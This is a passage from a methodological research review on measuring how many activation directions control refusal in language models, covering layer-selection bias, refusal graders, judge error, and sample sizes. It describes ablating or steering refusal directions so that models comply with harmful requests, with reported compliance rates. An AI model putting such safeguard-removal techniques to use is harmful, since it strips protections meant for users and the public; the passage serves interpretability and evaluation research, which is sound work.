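A probe score could fall because the signal weakened or because it moved to a direction the probe does not measure. An intervention favors the first explanation. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that lowered the score at the cliff, and disabling a small number of them could bring the share of harmful replies below 10%. So a researcher who uses only the tokens after the cliff may find a small difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which would make the estimated direction noisy. The tokens before the cliff, where the score is level, would give a clearer direction, but one that the model partly overrides before it answers.

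In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how the reasoning text affects an intervention on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Using 100 harmful prompts that the model always refused, they pushed its activations away from refusal along a direction taken from either the end of the instruction or the end of the reasoning. They also varied which reasoning text the model had in its context.

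| Source of the direction | Reasoning before the answer | Highest compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of instruction | Original | 39% |
| End of reasoning | Original | 43% |
| End of instruction | None | 70% |
| End of instruction | Newly written during the intervention | 94% |
| No intervention on the answer | Written during an earlier intervention | 48% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the written reasoning jointly maintain refusal, and that a single direction does not fully account for it. But their results do not point to a second dimension. One direction gave 94% when the model could write new reasoning. When the original reasoning stayed in place, later layers could attend to its arguments for refusing and compute the refusal signal again, which would weaken an intervention even along the right direction. A test that keeps the reasoning fixed could therefore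 make one dimension look insufficient even when it is enough.

### Choosing the layer by the score that is reported

Most of these studies try many layers and report the best one. If the researcher uses the same prompts to choose the layer and to measure its effect, the reported effect is too large on average, because the chosen layer tends to be one where chance raised the measured effect.

Suppose removing one direction gives a true compliance rate of 50% at each of 30 layers. With 100 test prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 rates would average about 60%. The actual overestimate is usually smaller because all layers are tested on the same prompts and neighboring layers have similar directions.

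The way a researcher chooses the layer can raise or lower the estimated dimension. A researcher might choose the best layer for a single direction and keep it when testing larger subspaces. This favors the single direction, so the curve of behavioral effect against subspace size may seem to level off at one dimension. If the researcher instead chooses a new layer and a new set of directions for every size, larger subspaces offer more combinations to try, and one is more likely to score well by chance. The curve may then keep rising after the true gains have stopped.

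The replications on small models chose layers using the same scores they report, which can inflate those scores. In Qwen-1.8B, the three best settings scored 91%, 91% and 90%, so luck probably added little. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer scored 21% and the next 15%. Some of that lead may be luck, but correcting for it would only lower the 21%, so the single direction would still perform poorly. The rates in Yang and colleagues' experiment are also the highest across layers. Choosing the best layer cannot explain the gap between 39% and 94%, but the gap between 39% and 43% means little.

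Cosines can be biased in the same way. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, for example, reports cosines from the layer where its two directions agree best.

One way to avoid the bias is to choose the layer by how well it separates the two groups of prompts, without measuring behavior. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested this on a range of behaviors. When the directions came from activations averaged over many tokens, the layer with the best separation achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement. The method was least reliable for directions read at the last token, which is where most refusal studies read them.

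The more dependable remedy is to use separate data for selection and testing. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction on validation prompts and tested it on others, and *SteeringSafety* (2025) also chooses layers on a validation split. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues faced the same problem when they selected the prompts that most often got past a model's refusals. They selected the prompts using half of the model's replies and measured the success rate on the other half.

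Choosing a layer on separate data can still favor one method over another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layers on training data using a difference-in-means direction, and acknowledges that this slightly favors difference-in-means when it later compares methods at those layers. A comparison between one direction and several has the same weakness unless the researcher chooses the layer separately for each number of directions, on prompts not used in the final test.

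## How the measure of refusal changes the estimate

An estimate based on behavior also depends on how the researcher identifies refusals. When Arditi and colleagues ablated one direction in Llama-3 8B, 99% of replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 2 labeled only 85% of replies unsafe. If controlling refusal requires a score of at least 90%, one direction is enough by the first measure but not by the second.

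### Stock phrases and opening words

Phrase matching is the simplest measure. Arditi and colleagues' version checks whether the reply contains any of 12 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it misses refusals worded differently. It also counts a reply as a refusal if the model declines and then supplies the harmful content anyway.

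Interventions can cause phrase matching to miss more refusals. If a direction partly represents the words a model usually uses to open a refusal, ablating it may lead the model to refuse in different words. Phrase matching would count these responses as non-refusals, and the estimated dimension would be too low.

A second measure, which Arditi and colleagues used to choose their direction, is the probability that the reply opens with a word typical of refusals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using token probabilities because they have no sampling noise. In an example where prompts range evenly from easy to hard, using them reduces the variance of the average score by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled reply per prompt.

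But a reply's opening words don't always show whether the model is refusing. The reply explaining that the Earth is round began "I'm happy to help!", and Llama-3's refusals also begin with "I". In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger describes a reply in which Gemma 2 2B began with "Sure" and then refused, and notes that Qwen 3 starts its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it then refuses. He therefore turned off the written reasoning when he fitted refusal cones to Qwen 3, but he tested the models on replies that included it. This mismatch may partly explain why the cones suppressed so little refusal in Qwen 3 8B.

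Averaging log-odds over prompts can also hide refusals. If the log-odds of refusal are −10 for one prompt and 2 for another, the average is −4, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 2%. But the model has an 88% chance of opening its response to the second prompt with a refusal.

### Trained classifiers and graders of harmful content

WildGuard is a model trained to recognize refusals, among other things. Joad and colleagues compared its labels with those of three human annotators on 450 replies to XSTest prompts. On the 401 replies where the annotators agreed, WildGuard gave the same label 96.3% of the time, and phrase matching did so 90.0% of the time. On all 450, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. Many of the disputed replies asked for clarification or offered partial help after a disclaimer, and WildGuard tended to label these as refusals. The refusal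 rate measured with WildGuard may therefore stay high after an intervention that turns firm refusals into hesitant answers.

Other graders check whether a reply provides the requested harmful content. HarmBench's classifier labels each reply as an instance of the harmful behavior or not. StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of 0 and rates other replies from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing they are. An average StrongREJECT score of 0.5 doesn't mean the model complied with half the requests, because every reply could have scored 0.5.

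*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six such graders against human labels. On 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT's method agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, agreed most often, at 92.3%.

A second set contained 330 replies, none of them explicit refusals, and human annotators judged only 73 (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. One grader, the JailbreakBench judge, agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of this set. Mu's figures imply that it labeled about 85 replies as successful, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 successful ones. The success rate based on its labels, 26%, was close to the human rate only because the wrongly labeled successes and the missed ones partly canceled out.

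### General models as judges

Many researchers instead ask a general language model to judge replies. In *GuidedBench* (2025), three such models agreed with two human experts on 88.5% to 97.1% of 700 items, while the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%. Even with agreement this high, the measured compliance rate can be inaccurate.

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 replies to jailbreak prompts into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. Depending on the grader, 38.4% to 61.4% of the replies were not refusals, but only 1.0% to 24.8% were compliant. Three small graders labeled most compliant replies as evasive. On a second set of 900 replies, one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled none as compliant, while the reference grader labeled 128 as compliant. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the labels because most replies were clear refusals.

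If a judge made the same error in an ablation study, it would look as if no number of directions controlled refusal. The error might be less common there, because in Bin Safi's data it occurred most often with requests framed as fiction or history, and ablation studies usually use plain requests. Results also vary between larger judges. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two recent safety judges, with 8 and 20 billion parameters, gave success rates about 30% apart for two of the models tested.

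### One set of replies, several dimensions

Suppose a researcher ablates subspaces of increasing size and sorts the replies to 100 harmful prompts by hand:

| Directions ablated | Refusal | Coherent but not useful | Useful harmful answer | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 37 | 55 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 21 | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 92 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 71 | 25 |

At a success threshold of 90%, refusal has one dimension if success means the model doesn't refuse, and three if it means the model gives a useful harmful answer. A useful answer is never a refusal, so requiring a useful answer cannot raise the success rate. The stricter measure therefore gives at least as many dimensions at any threshold.

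The stricter measure also depends on what the model knows. Winninger describes Llama 3.2 1B agreeing to a request about hacking a bank, then writing a script that did nothing. Removing more refusal directions doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks, so a weak model may never reach 90%, even if one direction controls all its refusals.

The boundary between refusal and evasion also matters. Some replies in Bin Safi's data explained how to prevent the harm the user had asked how to cause. Counting these as evasion, along with two other revisions to one grader's labels, raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%. The compliance rate barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. A study that counts non-refusals could therefore cross a 50% threshold just by changing its grading rules.

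A measure with more categories can reveal more directions. For small interventions, the probabilities of *c* outcomes can change along at most *c* − 1 dimensions, because they always add up to 1. With two outcomes, refusing and answering, the limit is one. If the researcher counts answers, refusals that cite safety, refusals that cite the model's abilities and requests for clarification separately, there are four outcomes and the limit is three. So the 11 directions of Joad and colleagues could have similar effects on the refusal rate but different effects on the reasons the model gives.

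### How judging errors change the curve

If a judge recognizes a share *TPR* of true successes and wrongly accepts a share *FPR* of failures, the reported success rate is

reported rate = *TPR* × true rate + *FPR* × (1 − true rate)

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how a judge's errors can change the apparent strength of an attack. The same errors flatten the behavioral curve in an ablation study. If a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, it would report a rise in the success rate from 92% to 96% as a rise from 83.6% to 86.8%. It would report only 90% even if every reply were a success, so a study with a 95% threshold would probably never reach it.

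The judge's error rates may also change as the researcher removes more directions and the replies become stranger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems with the same true success rate receive expected scores of 46% and 60% because the judge makes different errors on each. A behavioral curve could likewise rise or fall because the judge's errors changed, even if the true refusal rate did not.

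Trying several directions on each prompt and keeping the best result, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Even with JADES's false positive rate of 5.8%, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success 45% of the time (1 − 0.942¹⁰) if the errors were independent.

### Incoherent replies and lost abilities

With five directions, none of the replies in the example above is a refusal, but a quarter are incoherent. Wang and colleagues' coherence requirement addresses this problem.

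Telling a judge to set such replies aside may not be enough. Bin Safi's prompts included 100 encoded requests, and the models often garbled the decoding. The reference grader labeled none of the replies to these requests as compliant, yet it counted 99 as non-refusals. The eight graders' counts of non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in African languages, has a separate label, "deflected", for replies that neither refuse nor comply. In these cases, the model often seems not to have understood the request.

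Researchers also need to test the model on harmless tasks, since it can still write fluent replies to harmful requests after losing other abilities. If removing a third direction raises compliance by 5 points but lowers mathematics scores by 20, that direction may be involved in general processing that refusal also depends on. Comparing subspaces whose removal causes similar damage to other abilities helps separate the loss of refusal from that damage.

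The choice of test affects how much damage ablation appears to do. In the largest model of each of five families, Arditi and colleagues found that ablation changed scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 1.4 points, while TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss, so some of the drop may come from the loss of refusal rather than damage to other abilities. Winninger argues that error on ordinary text is also a poor guide to damage in reasoning models, and he tested them on MMLU with their full written reasoning.

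Adding directions requires the same check. When Joad and colleagues went from the weakest to the strongest setting they tested in Gemma, refusal of harmful prompts rose only from 89–97% to 98–100%, but refusal of harmless prompts rose from 20–29% to 88–100%.

### How many prompts it takes to find a plateau

In the hand-sorted example, the share of replies without a refusal rises from 92% with one direction to 96% with two. A researcher might conclude that the curve has leveled off. If each condition uses a different set of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is

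√(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.96 × 0.04/100) = 0.033

The gap of 4 points is therefore only about 1.2 standard errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 11 points. The second direction might do nothing or stop most of the remaining refusals.

A test at the usual 5% significance level would detect a true gap of this size only about 22% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researcher needs

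(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.96 × 0.04)/0.04² ≈ 550

prompts per condition. The judge with 10% errors of each kind would raise this to about 1,900, because it shrinks the gap and adds noise.

Many published plateaus were measured on far fewer prompts. Piras and colleagues used 159. Their result for Llama 3 8B rose by 5.7 points between two and seven directions, which is about 1.4 standard errors if the conditions are treated as independent. The data are consistent with either a plateau at two directions or a further rise.

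To establish a plateau, a researcher should decide in advance how small a gain is negligible and then show that the data exclude anything larger. Failing to find a significant gain is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses preset bounds of this kind to test whether a model's behavior has changed. If the true rate is 92% in both conditions, ruling out a gain of more than 5 points takes about 360 prompts per condition, using a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

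Comparing many subspace sizes also makes it more likely that some difference between them will appear by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Testing the same prompts in both conditions

Most ablation studies already test every subspace size on the same prompts, so they can compare sizes more precisely by measuring the change in refusal on each prompt. This removes much of the variation that arises because models refuse some prompts more readily than others. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions.

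Only prompts whose outcome changes contribute to the difference. If the larger subspace gains a share *g* of the prompts and loses a share *l*, the standard error is

√((*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²)/*n*)

For the same rise from 92% to 96%, the number of prompts needed depends on how many outcomes change:

| Comparison | Standard error with 100 prompts | Prompts needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 3.3 points | About 550 |
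| Same prompts, 6% gained and 2% lost | 2.8 points | About 400 |
| Same prompts, 4% gained and none lost | 2.0 points | About 200 |

Even with pairing, 100 prompts are too few. In the best case, four prompts change and all are gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), so this result is not significant at the 5% level. The standard error of 2.0 points overstates the evidence because the normal approximation works poorly with so few changes.

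An inconsistent judge also adds noise unrelated to the model. When Bin Safi's reference grader labeled the first set of replies three times, its labels disagreed on 12.1% of them, although the overall compliance rate varied by only 0.4 points. Taking the majority of several labels would reduce this noise.

Repeated replies and reworded or translated prompts do not count as independent tests. Miller calculated standard errors for a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when all 2,500 items were treated as independent and 1.62 when the translations of each question were grouped. Likewise, a refusal study with 50 requests and ten wordings of each provides less information than one with 500 different requests.

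### What a report should state

Bin Safi proposes eight items for any study of jailbreak success, including the exact grader, its full instructions and the number of replies in each class. A study that estimates refusal's dimension should state at least the following:

- **Prompts and context.** The source of the test prompts, any filtering, and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model. Arditi and colleagues' edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.
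- **Judge.** The exact model and instructions, how many times it labeled each reply, and its agreement with human labels on replies from the edited model.
- **Outcomes at every subspace size.** Separate counts of refusals, evasions, useful harmful answers and incoherent replies.
- **Side effects.** Results on harmless prompts and general abilities at the same subspace sizes.
- **Rule for the dimension.** The threshold, or the largest gain that counts as negligible, chosen before the test.
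- **Uncertainty.** The number of independent prompts, and a confidence interval for each gain based on changes in individual prompts.

The method, layer and token position belong in the report too. A comparable result might read: "Ablating two directions produced coherent, useful answers to 91% of 500 new prompts. Ablating a third as well produced such answers to 15 more prompts but lost them on 10 others, a net gain of 1 percentage point (95% interval: −1 to 3), below our preset limit of 5 points."
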